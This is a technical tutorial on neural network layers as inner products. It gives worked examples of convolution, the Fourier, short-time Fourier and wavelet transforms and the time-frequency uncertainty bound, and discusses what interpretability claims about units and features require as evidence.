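# Reading neural network layers as inner products: convolution, Fourier and time-frequency transforms

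## Signals, inner products and what a layer computes

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Each layer of the network takes in a list of numbers and passes another list to the next layer. Most of the arithmetic inside a layer consists of inner products. An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

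Engineers used inner products to analyze sound, images and other signals long before neural networks became common. Convolution, the Fourier transform, the short-time Fourier transform and the wavelet transform all compare a signal with a family of functions by taking inner products. *Transforms*, a chapter of *Rhythm and Transforms*, presents Fourier, wavelet and other transforms as "united in their use of inner products". A Fourier transform always uses sinusoids, whereas a layer uses functions learned in training. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, so researchers use the theory of these transforms to describe what a trained layer measures. They still need evidence that the description is true of a given network.

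### Signals as vectors

A signal here is any list of N numbers, such as successive samples of a sound or the brightness of each pixel in an image. DSPRelated's *Geometric Signal Theory*, an online textbook chapter, treats this list as a vector, which is a point in N-dimensional space or the arrow from the origin to that point. Adding two signals entry by entry mixes them, and multiplying a signal by a constant changes its volume. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared entries. Its norm, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the energy and equals the length of the arrow. For example, the two-sample signal (2, 3) has energy 4 + 9 = 13 and norm about 3.61.

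For two real signals x and g the inner product is

⟨x, g⟩ = x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + … + x_N g_N.

Its geometric meaning comes from multiplying out the squared distance between x and g, which gives ‖x − g‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖g‖² − 2⟨x, g⟩. The law of cosines from school geometry has the same form, with 2‖x‖‖g‖ cos θ in the last place, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. Hence

⟨x, g⟩ = ‖x‖ ‖g‖ cos θ.

In spaces with too many dimensions to draw, this equation defines the angle. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the cosine stays between −1 and 1, and it reaches those limits only when one vector is a multiple of the other. Dividing the inner product by both norms gives the cosine, which is called the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

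For x = (2, 3) and g = (4, 1), the inner product is 8 + 3 = 11, the norms are 3.61 and 4.12, and the cosine similarity is 0.74, an angle of about 42 degrees. Doubling x doubles the inner product to 22 but leaves the angle unchanged. The signal (2, 0.5) points exactly along g, so its cosine similarity is 1, but its inner product with g is only 8.5, less than the 11 for x, which is longer but less aligned. The inner product depends on both similarity and size, so its value alone is not enough to determine how similar two signals are.

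A candidate can also score higher because its norm is larger. Suppose the signal is (1, 1) and the candidates are (1, 1) and (3, 0). The first candidate is identical to the signal but scores 2, while the second scores 3. As *Transforms* points out, the candidate with the largest inner product is sure to be the closest only if all candidates have the same norm. The definition of a neural network layer doesn't require its weight vectors to have equal norms.

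The projection of x onto g is the point nearest to x on the line through g, and it equals (⟨x, g⟩ / ‖g‖²) g. In the example, this is 11/17 of (4, 1), or about (2.59, 0.65). The remainder of x, about (−0.59, 2.35), has an inner product of zero with g, which means the two are orthogonal, or at right angles. Adding a vector orthogonal to g changes x but not its inner product with g. For example, (2, 3) and (1, 7) both have an inner product of 11 with (4, 1).

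### Rebuilding a signal from its coefficients

One inner product therefore fixes one coordinate of the signal and leaves the others free. To recover the whole signal takes at least N of them. The tidiest arrangement is an orthonormal basis, a set of N vectors g₁, …, g_N that all have norm 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The members of any family with which one compares a signal are its atoms, and the inner product of the signal with one atom is a coefficient. With an orthonormal basis, each coefficient times its atom, summed over all the atoms, returns the signal exactly:

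x = ⟨x, g₁⟩g₁ + … + ⟨x, g_N⟩g_N.

In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2, form an orthonormal basis. They are also the two sinusoids of the Fourier transform for signals of length two, one constant and one alternating. The signal (2, 3) has coefficients 5/√2 and −1/√2 in this basis, so the sum of the basis vectors weighted by these coefficients is 2.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (2, 3).

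The squared coefficients also add up to the signal's energy, since 25/2 + 1/2 = 13. This holds in any orthonormal basis and is called Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras' theorem in N dimensions. If some coefficients are discarded, the squared error therefore equals their energy. *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing* (Mallat, 2008) gives an example with an image of 256 × 256 pixels and a basis of wavelets, which are short, localised oscillations of various sizes. Keeping only the largest sixteenth of the coefficients loses about 0.5% of the energy, while keeping the same number of coefficients from the coarsest wavelets, regardless of the image, loses 1.4%.

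Adding the projections recovers the signal above because the two vectors are orthogonal. The vectors (1, 1) and (0, 1) point in different directions but not at right angles, and the projections of (2, 3) onto them add up to (2.5, 5.5) instead of (2, 3). The two inner products, 5 and 3, still determine the signal, but rebuilding it requires a different pair of vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 1): 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (2, 3). With (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the signal cannot be recovered, because the second inner product is always the first with its sign reversed. Training does not generally produce orthonormal weight vectors, so whether a neural network layer's input can be recovered has to be checked in each case.

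### Cosine and sine together

Complex numbers are useful here because a sinusoid has both a frequency and a phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts, and one real inner product cannot separate the two. Over four samples, a cosine that completes one cycle is (1, 0, −1, 0) and the sine of the same frequency is (0, 1, 0, −1). Their inner product is zero, so a test for that frequency using only the cosine would miss the sine.

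Taking inner products with both the cosine and the sine solves this. The cosine wave gives 2 and 0, the sine wave gives 0 and 2, and a wave halfway between them, about (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71), gives 1.41 and 1.41. In all three cases, the square root of the sum of the two squares is 2. This value measures how much of the frequency the signal contains, whatever the phase, and the ratio of the two inner products gives the phase.

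A complex number c + id, where i² = −1, can hold such a pair. The complex sinusoid e^{iωn} = cos ωn + i sin ωn combines both waves, so a single inner product with it gives both results. For complex vectors, the definition of the inner product must also conjugate the second vector, which means reversing the sign of the imaginary part of each entry. Without conjugation, the nonzero vector (1, i) would have energy 1 + i² = 0 instead of 2.

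### Units, biases and the ReLU

In a fully connected layer every unit receives the entire input. A unit has a weight vector w and one further number, its bias b, and it computes

y = max(0, ⟨x, w⟩ + b).

The function max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Other nonlinear functions can replace it, but some nonlinearity is essential because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any single number that a network computes from its input, including a weighted combination of several neurons.

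Among inputs of equal norm, the one that points along w has the largest inner product with it. People therefore regard the weight vector as a template for what the unit responds to, and the negative of the bias as a threshold that the inner product must exceed. Tomasi (2021), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Nets*, illustrates this with a recording of the attack of a drumbeat, 25 samples long and scaled to norm 1. Two other clips, also scaled to norm 1, have inner products with it of about 0.999 and 0.241. Any threshold between these values separates the first clip, which closely matches the drumbeat, from the second.

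The example depends on how the clips are scaled. With a threshold of 0.5, so that b = −0.5, the unit's outputs are 0.499 and 0. If the poorly matching clip is three times as loud, its inner product rises to 0.723 and the output to 0.223. If the good match plays at 40% of its volume, its inner product falls to 0.40 and the output is zero. Unless a network includes a normalising step, the norm of a unit's input depends on the earlier layers, so a large output can mean either a good match or a strong input.

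A layer contains many units. To recognise four instruments, Tomasi would use four templates and four biases, and the layer would output four numbers. If the weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the layer computes max(0, Wx + b), with the maximum taken separately for each entry.

### Convolutional layers

A longer recording raises a different problem, which is to find every drumbeat in it, wherever it falls. In a clip of 100 samples, a template of 25 samples fits in 76 positions. One could assign a unit to each position, all with the same 25 weights and with zeros elsewhere. The matrix W then has 76 rows and 100 columns, or 7,600 entries, but only 25 different weights. A convolutional layer is this arrangement. The short weight vector is its kernel, and the output at position i is the inner product of the kernel with the stretch of signal that begins at i, plus a bias, followed by the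 ReLU. (Strictly speaking, convolution reverses the kernel first. Neural network software usually skips the reversal and keeps the name.)

Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, describe the same procedure for images. The layer takes the inner product of the kernel with a patch around each location, then applies the nonlinearity. Because every location gets the same weights, shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount, apart from effects at the borders. This property is called translation equivariance. Kundu and Kondor also prove that, conversely, any linear map with this property consists of inner products with shifted copies of one function, under mild conditions and apart from special cases such as the map that returns its input unchanged.

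A layer normally has many kernels, and each produces its own output sequence or image, called a channel. Inputs have channels too, such as the red, green and blue of a colour image, and a kernel spans all of them. The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves between successive inner products. With a stride of 4, the drumbeat kernel would produce 19 outputs instead of 76.

A convolutional layer needs far fewer parameters than a fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes. Tomasi's example is the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012. Its first layer applies 96 kernels of 11 × 11 pixels, with a stride of 4, to a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each kernel has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and a bias, so the layer has about 35,000 parameters. Its output has 55 × 55 × 96 entries, and a fully connected layer of that size would need nearly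 44 billion parameters.

### Measuring and detecting

In one sense, a unit trivially measures something. A unit in the first layer computes ⟨x, w⟩ + b, so we know without any experiment that its value before the ReLU gives the component of the input x along w, exactly and for every input. From the second layer on, the inner product is with the outputs of the layer below, so the value gives a component of those outputs, not of the signal itself.

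People usually want to go further and say that a unit detects edges, curves or a pitch. This usage comes from neuroscience, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to the "fly detectors" that Lettvin and colleagues found in the frog's retina in 1959 and the edge-sensitive cells that Hubel and Wiesel described in the visual cortex in 1962. Such a claim ties the unit's output to a property that a person can name, and it can be wrong in several ways. The weights are an uncertain guide to what a unit detects, because the weights that extract a quantity often differ from the pattern that the quantity produces in the data.

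Looking only at the inputs that produce a strong response can be misleading. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit for pets and six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. "Animal" fits every picture that activates the unit, so it does as well as "pet" on that test. "Dog" passes the opposite test, because every picture of a dog activates the unit. A good description has to account for both the inputs that activate the unit and those that do not. If we write the unit's activity as the list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and each label as a similar list, the cosine similarity between the unit and the label is 1 for "pet", 0.82 for "dog" and 0.71 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 scoring methods, and cosine similarity was one of five that passed two basic sanity checks.

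*Curve Detectors*, by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, studies a group of units in InceptionV1, an image classification network, and divides the claim that they detect curves into four: that curves cause the response, that curves of many sizes and colours do so, that nothing else does so to any important extent, and that the group as a whole covers all orientations. The evidence for the first two is strong. One unit, 3b:379, has an average value of about −200 before the ReLU, and its output is above zero in only 11% of cases. Many of the pictures that excite it most are of clocks, but when the researchers traced the response back to its causes in the image, they found that the curves produced it. Simple drawings of curves drove the unit as far as 24 standard deviations above its average. However, tiny changes in orientation or curvature could alter the response dramatically, so "detector" is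 a looser word here than it would be for a calibrated instrument.

The third claim is false for some units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a unit in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats, which share no visible property. Such units are usually called polysemantic.

A correct description may still be of something that the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of networks, expects of any claimed feature that raising or suppressing it should change the related behaviour. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sort claims about a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network may encode, into six levels:

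1. Some method of reading the layer's outputs predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores them.
2. A method of a stated type, for example a single inner product, recovers the feature to a stated accuracy.
3. The direction that encodes the feature is recoverable from samples of the layer's outputs.
4. Replacing the layer's outputs by a reconstruction from the features preserves the network's behaviour.
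5. Changing the feature changes the behaviour through the route that the explanation proposes.
6. The explanation predicts the results of interventions to which nobody had fitted it.

A higher one of these levels does not always imply the one below it. The second level depends on the type of readout, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. Let two features each be present (1) or absent (0), and let a layer store only their difference, which is the inner product of the pair with (1, −1). Suppose each feature is present in one input in ten, independently of the other. The best linear readout explains half the variance of either feature. A ReLU readout, which treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second, explains 89%, because it errs only when both are present. Someone who tried only linear readouts could wrongly conclude that the layer had lost most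 of this information.

Evidence about whether a unit measures or detects something comes from theorems about what a layer keeps or loses, controlled tests of single units, and inspection of the filters in trained networks. Researchers have also trained networks on tasks with a known Fourier solution and built methods that explain a network's predictions in terms of frequency.

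## Convolution, Fourier, short-time Fourier and wavelet transforms written as inner products

All of this evidence relies on terms from signal analysis, such as frequency, band, window and scale. These terms come from transforms that share one general formula, which *Time Meets Frequency*, a chapter of Mallat's *Wavelet Tour*, sets out. For any family of atoms φ_γ, labeled by γ, the transform of a signal x is the collection of inner products ⟨x, φ_γ⟩. The transforms differ only in their atoms and labels.

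Two signals of eight samples will serve as test cases:

x = (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0)

z = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The signal x contains two cycles of a wave and has energy 4. The signal z contains one cycle followed by silence and has energy 2. x[n] denotes sample n of x, where n runs from 0 to N − 1 and here N = 8. Both signals are circular, so sample 0 follows sample 7 and a kernel that slides past the right-hand end continues at the left.

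### Convolution and cross-correlation

The convolution of x with a kernel h is the signal

(x ∗ h)[m] = Σₙ x[n] h[m − n].

For a fixed output position m, the convolution sum Σₙ x[n] h[m − n] is the inner product of x with the list whose nth entry is h[m − n], conjugated if h is complex. Because n has a minus sign, this list is the kernel reversed and shifted to position m.

The backwards order has a physical origin. Suppose a clap in a room produces an immediate sound h[0], an echo h[1] one step later, an echo h[2] after that, and so on. At time m a listener hears the newest sample of the signal multiplied by h[0], plus the sample before it multiplied by h[1], plus the one before that multiplied by h[2], and so on. Later samples of the signal are therefore paired with earlier entries of h.

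Cross-correlation leaves the kernel the right way round:

y[m] = Σₙ x[n] w[n − m].

The atom of cross-correlation is the kernel w, shifted to position m. Convolution and cross-correlation give different results on an impulse, a signal with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Convolving it with (1, 2, 3) returns 1, 2, 3, and cross-correlating it with the same kernel returns 3, 2, 1.

*Design and Analysis of Convolutional Neural Layers* (Farag, 2023) states that a convolutional layer performs cross-correlation. Strict convolution reverses the kernel, so Tomasi's drumbeat template would match a drumbeat played backwards. The difference is harmless for trained kernels, since training with strict convolution would produce the same weights in reverse order. It matters when someone sets the weights by hand or plots a kernel to see its shape.

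Sliding the kernel (1, 0, −1) along a signal computes y[m] = x[m] − x[m + 2]. In the signal x, x[m + 2] = −x[m] for every m, so the output is 2x. For z the output is (2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0). The largest value is at position 0, where the three signal values under the kernel equal the kernel. The two values of −1 occur where the kernel overlaps only part of the wave, and the one at position 6 appears only because the signal wraps around.

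### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform of x is

X[k] = Σₙ x[n] e^{−2πikn/N} = ⟨x, e_k⟩, with e_k[n] = e^{2πikn/N}.

The exponent has a minus sign because the inner product of complex vectors conjugates the atom. Atom e_k completes k cycles over the signal's N samples. At a sampling rate of s samples per second, its frequency is ks/N hertz. For a continuous signal, an integral replaces the sum.

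The atoms are orthogonal. The inner product of e_k with e_l is the sum of e^{2πi(k−l)n/N} over n. If k and l differ, the terms are evenly spaced around a circle and cancel. If k = l, every term is 1 and the sum is N. Each atom thus has squared norm N instead of 1, so rebuilding the signal takes an extra division:

x = (1/N) Σ_k X[k] e_k.

For the same reason, the squared magnitudes of the coefficients add up to N times the energy of the signal.

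The signal x is a cosine with two cycles in eight samples, which equals (e₂ + e₆)/2, so its coefficients are 4 at k = 2 and k = 6 and zero elsewhere. Over eight samples e₆ is the conjugate of e₂, and a real signal always contains the two in equal amounts. The squares of the coefficients add up to 32, and dividing by 8 gives 4, the energy of x.

For z, each coefficient is X[k] = 1 − e^{−πik/2}, and the magnitudes for k = 0 to 7 are

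(0, √2, 2, √2, 0, √2, 2, √2).

The squared magnitudes of z's coefficients add up to 16, and 16/8 = 2 is the energy of z. Removing half of the wave has increased the number of nonzero coefficients from two to six. We can't tell from the magnitudes which half contains the wave. Shifting z by d places multiplies coefficient k by e^{−2πikd/8}, which has magnitude 1, so all the information about position is in the phases.

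### The convolution theorem and the frequency response

Sinusoids have a special relationship with convolution. Feed e_k into a convolution with any kernel h. Renaming the summation variable gives

(e_k ∗ h)[m] = Σₙ h[n] e^{2πik(m−n)/N} = e^{2πikm/N} Σₙ h[n] e^{−2πikn/N}.

The first factor on the right is e_k again, and the second is ĥ[k] = ⟨h, e_k⟩, the Fourier coefficient of the kernel, which does not depend on m. Convolution with h only multiplies e_k by this number, so e_k is an eigenvector of the convolution and ĥ[k] is its eigenvalue. Every convolution therefore has the same eigenvectors, as Mallat stresses, and only the eigenvalues depend on the kernel.

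We can write x as (1/N) Σ X[k] e_k. Convolution with h is linear and multiplies each e_k by ĥ[k], so the Fourier coefficients of x ∗ h are the products X[k] ĥ[k]. This is the convolution theorem.

The eigenvalues are the kernel's frequency response, and the size of each one is the gain at that frequency. For a layer that slides a real kernel without reversing it, each eigenvalue becomes its complex conjugate, so the gains stay the same and the phase shifts change sign. The kernel (1, 0, −1) has a gain of 2 at k = 2, which is why it turned x into 2x. Its other gains need no new calculation, because the kernel padded with zeros is the signal z. They are 0 for a constant signal, √2 for one cycle, 2 for two cycles, √2 for three, and 0 for the fastest alternation (1, −1, 1, −1, …). So this kernel, which compares two values two places apart, is also a filter that passes a middle band of frequencies.

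Applying the theorem to z gives the same energy as the earlier output. Multiplying the squared gains by the squared magnitudes of z's DFT gives (0, 4, 16, 4, 0, 4, 16, 4), which adds up to 48. Dividing by 8 gives 6, the energy of (2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0).

The convolution theorem depends on the choice of sinusoids, and multiplying coefficients in another family of atoms does not generally correspond to sliding a kernel. *Generalization of Convolution* (2026) derives the operation on two signals that corresponds to multiplying their coefficients in other families. For the atoms of the scale transform, which behave under stretching as sinusoids do under shifting, this operation contains g(t/t′) where ordinary convolution contains g(t − t′).

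Strides greater than 1 and the ReLU, both common in convolutional layers, also fall outside the theorem. With a stride of S, atoms k and k + N/S take the same values at the positions that remain, so those frequencies can't be distinguished in the output, which is called aliasing. To see the effect of the ReLU, take the kernel (1, 0, −1), which turns x into (2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0). The ReLU turns that into (2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), whose Fourier coefficients are 4 at k = 0, 2, 4 and 6. The ReLU has added a constant part (k = 0) and the fastest alternation (k = 4), which a convolution can't do because it only strengthens or weakens frequencies already present. The kernel's frequency response therefore describes the layer exactly only up to the nonlinearity.

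### The short-time Fourier transform

Fourier atoms extend over the whole signal, so no single coefficient can show when something happened. The short-time Fourier transform multiplies each sinusoid by a window g, a bump that is zero outside a short stretch of L samples. Its coefficients have two indices, the position m of the window and the frequency k:

S[m, k] = Σₙ x[n] g[n − m] e^{−2πikn/L} = ⟨x, g_{m,k}⟩, with g_{m,k}[n] = g[n − m] e^{2πikn/L}.

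The squared magnitudes |S[m, k]|², arranged as an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other, make up a spectrogram.

The simplest window consists of four ones. Windows starting at positions 0 and 4 cover the eight samples without overlap. For z, the first window contains (1, 0, −1, 0), with coefficients (0, 2, 0, 2) for k = 0 to 3, and the second contains only zeros. The squared coefficients add up to 8, and dividing by 4, the squared norm of each atom, gives 2, the energy of z. For x, both windows give (0, 2, 0, 2), and 16/4 = 4 is the energy of x. One cycle in four samples is the same frequency as two cycles in eight, so the frequency that appears in the Fourier transform of x also appears in the windowed transform, which also shows that z contains it only in the first half.

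In *TFN*, which describes a network that diagnoses machine faults from vibrations, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the atoms of time-frequency transforms orthogonal. The atoms in this example are orthogonal because the windows do not overlap. If the window moved by two samples instead of four, two of the atoms would have the real parts (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0), up to sign, and the inner product of these real parts is −1. Engineers usually let the windows overlap, and the resulting families are redundant.

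### The wavelet transform

A window has the same length at every frequency. The wavelet transform instead uses stretched and shifted copies of a single function ψ, the mother wavelet, whose average must be zero:

W(a, b) = ∫ x(t) ψ*_{a,b}(t) dt = ⟨x, ψ_{a,b}⟩, with ψ_{a,b}(t) = (1/√a) ψ((t − b)/a).

The star marks conjugation, a is the scale, and b is a position, not the bias of a unit. The factor 1/√a keeps the norm the same at every scale. At a fixed scale, varying b slides one kernel along the signal, so the transform is a set of convolutions, one for each scale, with the reversed and conjugated wavelet as the kernel. Because the wavelet has zero average, each convolution has zero gain at frequency zero and so passes a band of frequencies. *Time Meets Frequency* therefore describes the transform as filtering with dilated band-pass filters.

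The oldest wavelet, due to Alfréd Haar, equals 1 on the first half of its length and −1 on the second half. For eight samples, the Haar atoms are

- (1, −1)/√2, placed at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6;
- (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, placed at positions 0 and 4;
- (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)/√8;
- a constant, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√8, for the average that the wavelets leave out.

These eight vectors form an orthonormal basis. In the order of the list, the coefficients of z are (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), (1, 0), 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, the energy of z. All three nonzero coefficients belong to atoms in the first half of the signal. The coefficients of x are (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71), (1, 1), 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 4.

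Each transform gives eight numbers per signal. For the steady wave x, the Fourier transform has two nonzero coefficients, the windowed transform four and the Haar transform six. For the brief wave z, the counts are six, two and three. A family gives few large coefficients when its atoms resemble the signal, and none of the three is best for every signal.

The table sets the families side by side, with n or t running along the signal.

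| Transform | Atom | Index | What one coefficient means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with a real kernel h | h[m − n], the kernel reversed and moved | position m | The combined response, at position m, to all the input samples |
| Cross-correlation with a real kernel w, as in a convolutional layer | w[n − m], the kernel moved | position m | How strongly the stretch of signal starting at m contains the kernel |
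| Fourier | e^{2πikn/N} | frequency k | The amplitude and phase of one frequency over the whole signal |
| Short-time Fourier | g[n − m] e^{2πikn/L} | position m, frequency k | The amplitude and phase of one frequency near m |
| Wavelet | (1/√a) ψ((t − b)/a) | position b, scale a | How much the signal varies around b over a stretch whose length is proportional to a |

### The limit on joint resolution

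The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that no atom can occupy both a single instant and a single frequency.

Take a real window f with norm 1, centred at t = 0, that dies away quickly on both sides. Treat f(t)² as a probability distribution over time and let σ_t be its standard deviation, so that σ_t² = ∫ t² f(t)² dt. Define σ_ω in the same way from the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of f, with frequency in radians per second. Differentiating a sinusoid multiplies it by its frequency, so Parseval's identity gives σ_ω² = ∫ f′(t)² dt. The two spreads are thus the norms of the functions t f(t) and f′(t). Integration by parts gives their inner product:

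∫ t f(t) f′(t) dt = −½ ∫ f(t)² dt = −½.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the size of an inner product cannot exceed the product of the norms. Hence

σ_t σ_ω ≥ ½.

The product of the time and frequency spreads reaches its lower bound only when f′(t) is a multiple of t f(t), and the only such functions that decay to zero are Gaussians. Multiplying a window by a sinusoid shifts its spectrum without widening it, so the same bound holds for every windowed sinusoid. A Gaussian times a sinusoid, called a Gabor filter, therefore reaches the bound. The physicist Dennis Gabor proposed these functions in 1946.

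For music, *nnAudio* (Cheuk, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) considers a window of 2,048 samples at 44,100 samples per second, which lasts 46 milliseconds and gives frequencies 21.5 Hz apart. The two lowest notes on a piano, at 27.5 and 29.14 Hz, are only 1.64 Hz apart. Placing them one step apart on the Fourier grid takes a window of about 0.6 seconds, which is too long to show when the notes change in a fast passage.

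Every convolutional kernel of finite length responds to some extent outside its main band. Mallat proves that a function that is zero outside a finite interval cannot have a Fourier transform that is zero over a whole range of frequencies. Similarly, the gain of a kernel with finitely many weights can be zero only at isolated frequencies. The shape of the window determines how much leaks. According to *Time Meets Frequency*, the highest side band of an abrupt rectangular window peaks 13 decibels below the main band, at about 5% of its energy. For the smooth Hann window, the peak is 32 decibels below, at about 0.06%, but the main band is 1.6 times as wide.

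One can picture each atom as a rectangle in the time-frequency plane, σ_t wide and σ_ω high. The atoms of a short-time Fourier transform all have rectangles of the same shape. A wavelet at scale a has a rectangle a σ_t wide and σ_ω/a high, so the shape changes with scale but the area stays the same. Wavelets therefore have fine time resolution and coarse frequency resolution at high frequencies, and the reverse at low frequencies. Jean Morlet arrived at wavelets through his work on seismic exploration, where pulses of fixed length lasted too long at high frequencies to separate the echoes of thin, closely spaced layers of rock.

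The better tiling depends on the signal. *Time Meets Frequency* compares the two on a test signal with two tones of changing pitch and two short bursts. One burst is at a high frequency, close to one of the tones, and the spectrogram separates them well. The wavelet transform has coarser frequency resolution at high frequencies, so there they interfere. The constant-Q transform, popular for music, follows the wavelet pattern and keeps the number of cycles in each atom fixed. To cover a piano's range with 24 frequencies per octave at 44,100 samples per second, Cheuk and colleagues calculate that the longest kernel needs 54,727 samples. The same rule gives fewer than 400 samples for the highest note.

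### Why magnitude takes two kernels

A single real inner product depends on both the strength and the phase of a wave, as we saw with the four-sample waves in the previous section. When a layer slides its kernel, the phase changes at every step. Sliding the cosine kernel (1, 0, −1, 0) along x gives 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, which keeps returning to zero even though the wave is equally strong everywhere. The sine kernel (0, 1, 0, −1) gives 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2. The square root of the sum of the two squared outputs is 2 at every position.

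Chen and colleagues use this to distinguish their layer from earlier ones with real kernels. A real band-pass kernel outputs a filtered copy of the signal, which still oscillates. A pair of kernels followed by the square root shows how the signal's energy is distributed over time and frequency. *Time Meets Frequency* makes the same distinction among wavelets. Complex wavelets separate amplitude from phase and suit tones that change over time, while people often use real wavelets to find sudden transitions.

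Another way to remove the phase is to slide one real kernel in small steps and keep the largest output in each neighbourhood. The largest output of the cosine kernel on x is 2 over any four successive positions. *Learning Multiscale Features Directly From Waveforms* (2016) tested this in a network trained on sound, replacing the spectrogram with a convolutional layer that had the same number of filters and the same window length, followed by max pooling. The pooling kept the combined step at 20 milliseconds whatever the stride of the convolution. The learned layer outperformed the spectrogram as the stride fell below 2 milliseconds, but it needed more computation and memory. A cosine and sine pair can take large steps because it measures the magnitude at each position directly.

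### Layers with preset weights

These identities give a recipe for turning a convolutional layer into a classical transform. For a short-time Fourier transform with a window of L samples, set two kernels for each frequency k from 0 to L/2, namely

g[n] cos(2πkn/L) and −g[n] sin(2πkn/L).

With zero biases, no ReLU, and a stride equal to the hop size H (the distance between successive windows), the outputs of the two kernels at step j are the real and imaginary parts of the inner product with the atom at position jH. The only difference from the formula above is that the sinusoid restarts with each window, which multiplies each coefficient by a known number of magnitude 1 and leaves the spectrogram unchanged.

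For a window of four ones, the sine kernels for k = 0 and k = 2 are all zeros, which leaves the kernels (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, −1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). With a stride of 4, the second kernel returns (2, 0) for z and (2, 2) for x, and the others return zeros, as in the calculation by hand. If the layer must keep its ReLU, it also needs a sign-reversed copy of each kernel, because a = max(0, a) − max(0, −a).

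A wavelet transform uses one kernel for each scale, or two if the wavelet is complex. In the Haar example these are (1, −1)/√2 with a stride of 2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 with a stride of 4, and so on. Neural network software normally requires all kernels in a layer to have the same length, so one can pad the short ones with zeros or use a separate layer for each scale. The software's dilation setting inserts gaps between a kernel's weights, which differs from wavelet scaling. Dilating (1, −1) by two gives (1, 0, −1), whereas the Haar wavelet at twice the scale is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1).

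A layer with a large stride does not treat every shift of the signal alike. Shifting z by two places leaves its Fourier magnitudes unchanged but increases the number of nonzero Haar coefficients from three to five. *Basic Filters for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Music*, named below, avoids large first strides for a related purpose.

The filters in *Basic Filters for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Music* (2017) move 21 samples at a time, less than a quarter of the length of the shortest kernel. The network then averages the squared outputs in groups of 15, so the result has the same spacing in time as a short-time Fourier transform with a hop of 21 × 15 = 315 samples.

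Farag generalized this method by assigning the kernel weights in advance so that convolutional layers compute short-time Fourier, discrete-time Fourier and continuous wavelet transforms, as well as ordinary filters and matched filters, which are templates for a known waveform. He validated the layers on diagnosing machinery faults. A network built this way does its own preprocessing, so it can take the raw signal as input.

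Cheuk and colleagues did the same for sound. Their default layer has a Hann window of 2,048 samples and a hop of 512. It uses two kernels for each of 1,025 frequencies, or about 4.2 million preset weights. They write the layer as a strict convolution, so they list the cosine and sine in reverse order, which a layer that cross-correlates does not need. They compared its output with that of librosa, a standard audio library, on two tones of steadily rising pitch, an impulse and a chromatic piano scale. The short-time Fourier transforms agreed within a tolerance of 0.01. The two calculations are algebraically identical, so a difference of this size comes from the details of the programs. For the constant-Q transform, the tolerance had to be far looser, an absolute 0.8. The two programs used different algorithms for this transform, and librosa's repeatedly halves the sampling rate, which introduces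 slight aliasing.

*CENDRe* (2026), a method for explaining neural network predictions, includes layers for the short-time Fourier transform and the discrete wavelet transform. It leaves out the continuous wavelet transform because that lacks an exact inverse. In theory, the transform can be inverted with an integral over all scales, but a computer has to replace the integral with a finite sum, which makes the reconstruction approximate.

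### What the identities leave open

The identities above specify the form of the calculation but not the atoms, so they are not evidence about a trained network. They also apply to a layer with random weights, which computes inner products with random atoms.

*Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* (2016) hypothesizes that a convolutional layer has the same effect as a wavelet transform, because a wavelet transform is a convolution of the sound with wavelets. But it notes that wavelets are fixed in advance, whereas a layer's kernels depend on the data. For a layer to compute a wavelet transform, its kernels would have to be stretched copies of one function with zero average. For a short-time Fourier transform, they would have to come in cosine and sine pairs under a common window. One can check a trained layer for these properties, but the definition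 of a layer doesn't enforce them.

A shared stride is an even weaker resemblance. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (2017) compares the first layer of many earlier audio networks to a short-time Fourier transform because the layer's kernels moved by their full length or half of it, typically 10 to 20 milliseconds. The comparison covers how the windows move along the signal, but not the shapes inside them.

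A layer can be designed so that its kernels always remain time-frequency atoms. In the layer that Chen and colleagues designed, training adjusts only the parameters of a formula for the kernel, such as its frequency. This guarantees that the kernels can be interpreted in terms of frequency, but it doesn't show that a layer with free weights would have learned similar kernels. Cheuk and colleagues also let users train the kernels in their layer, using the original kernels as a starting point. After training, the layer computes a short-time Fourier transform only if its weights have kept their form.
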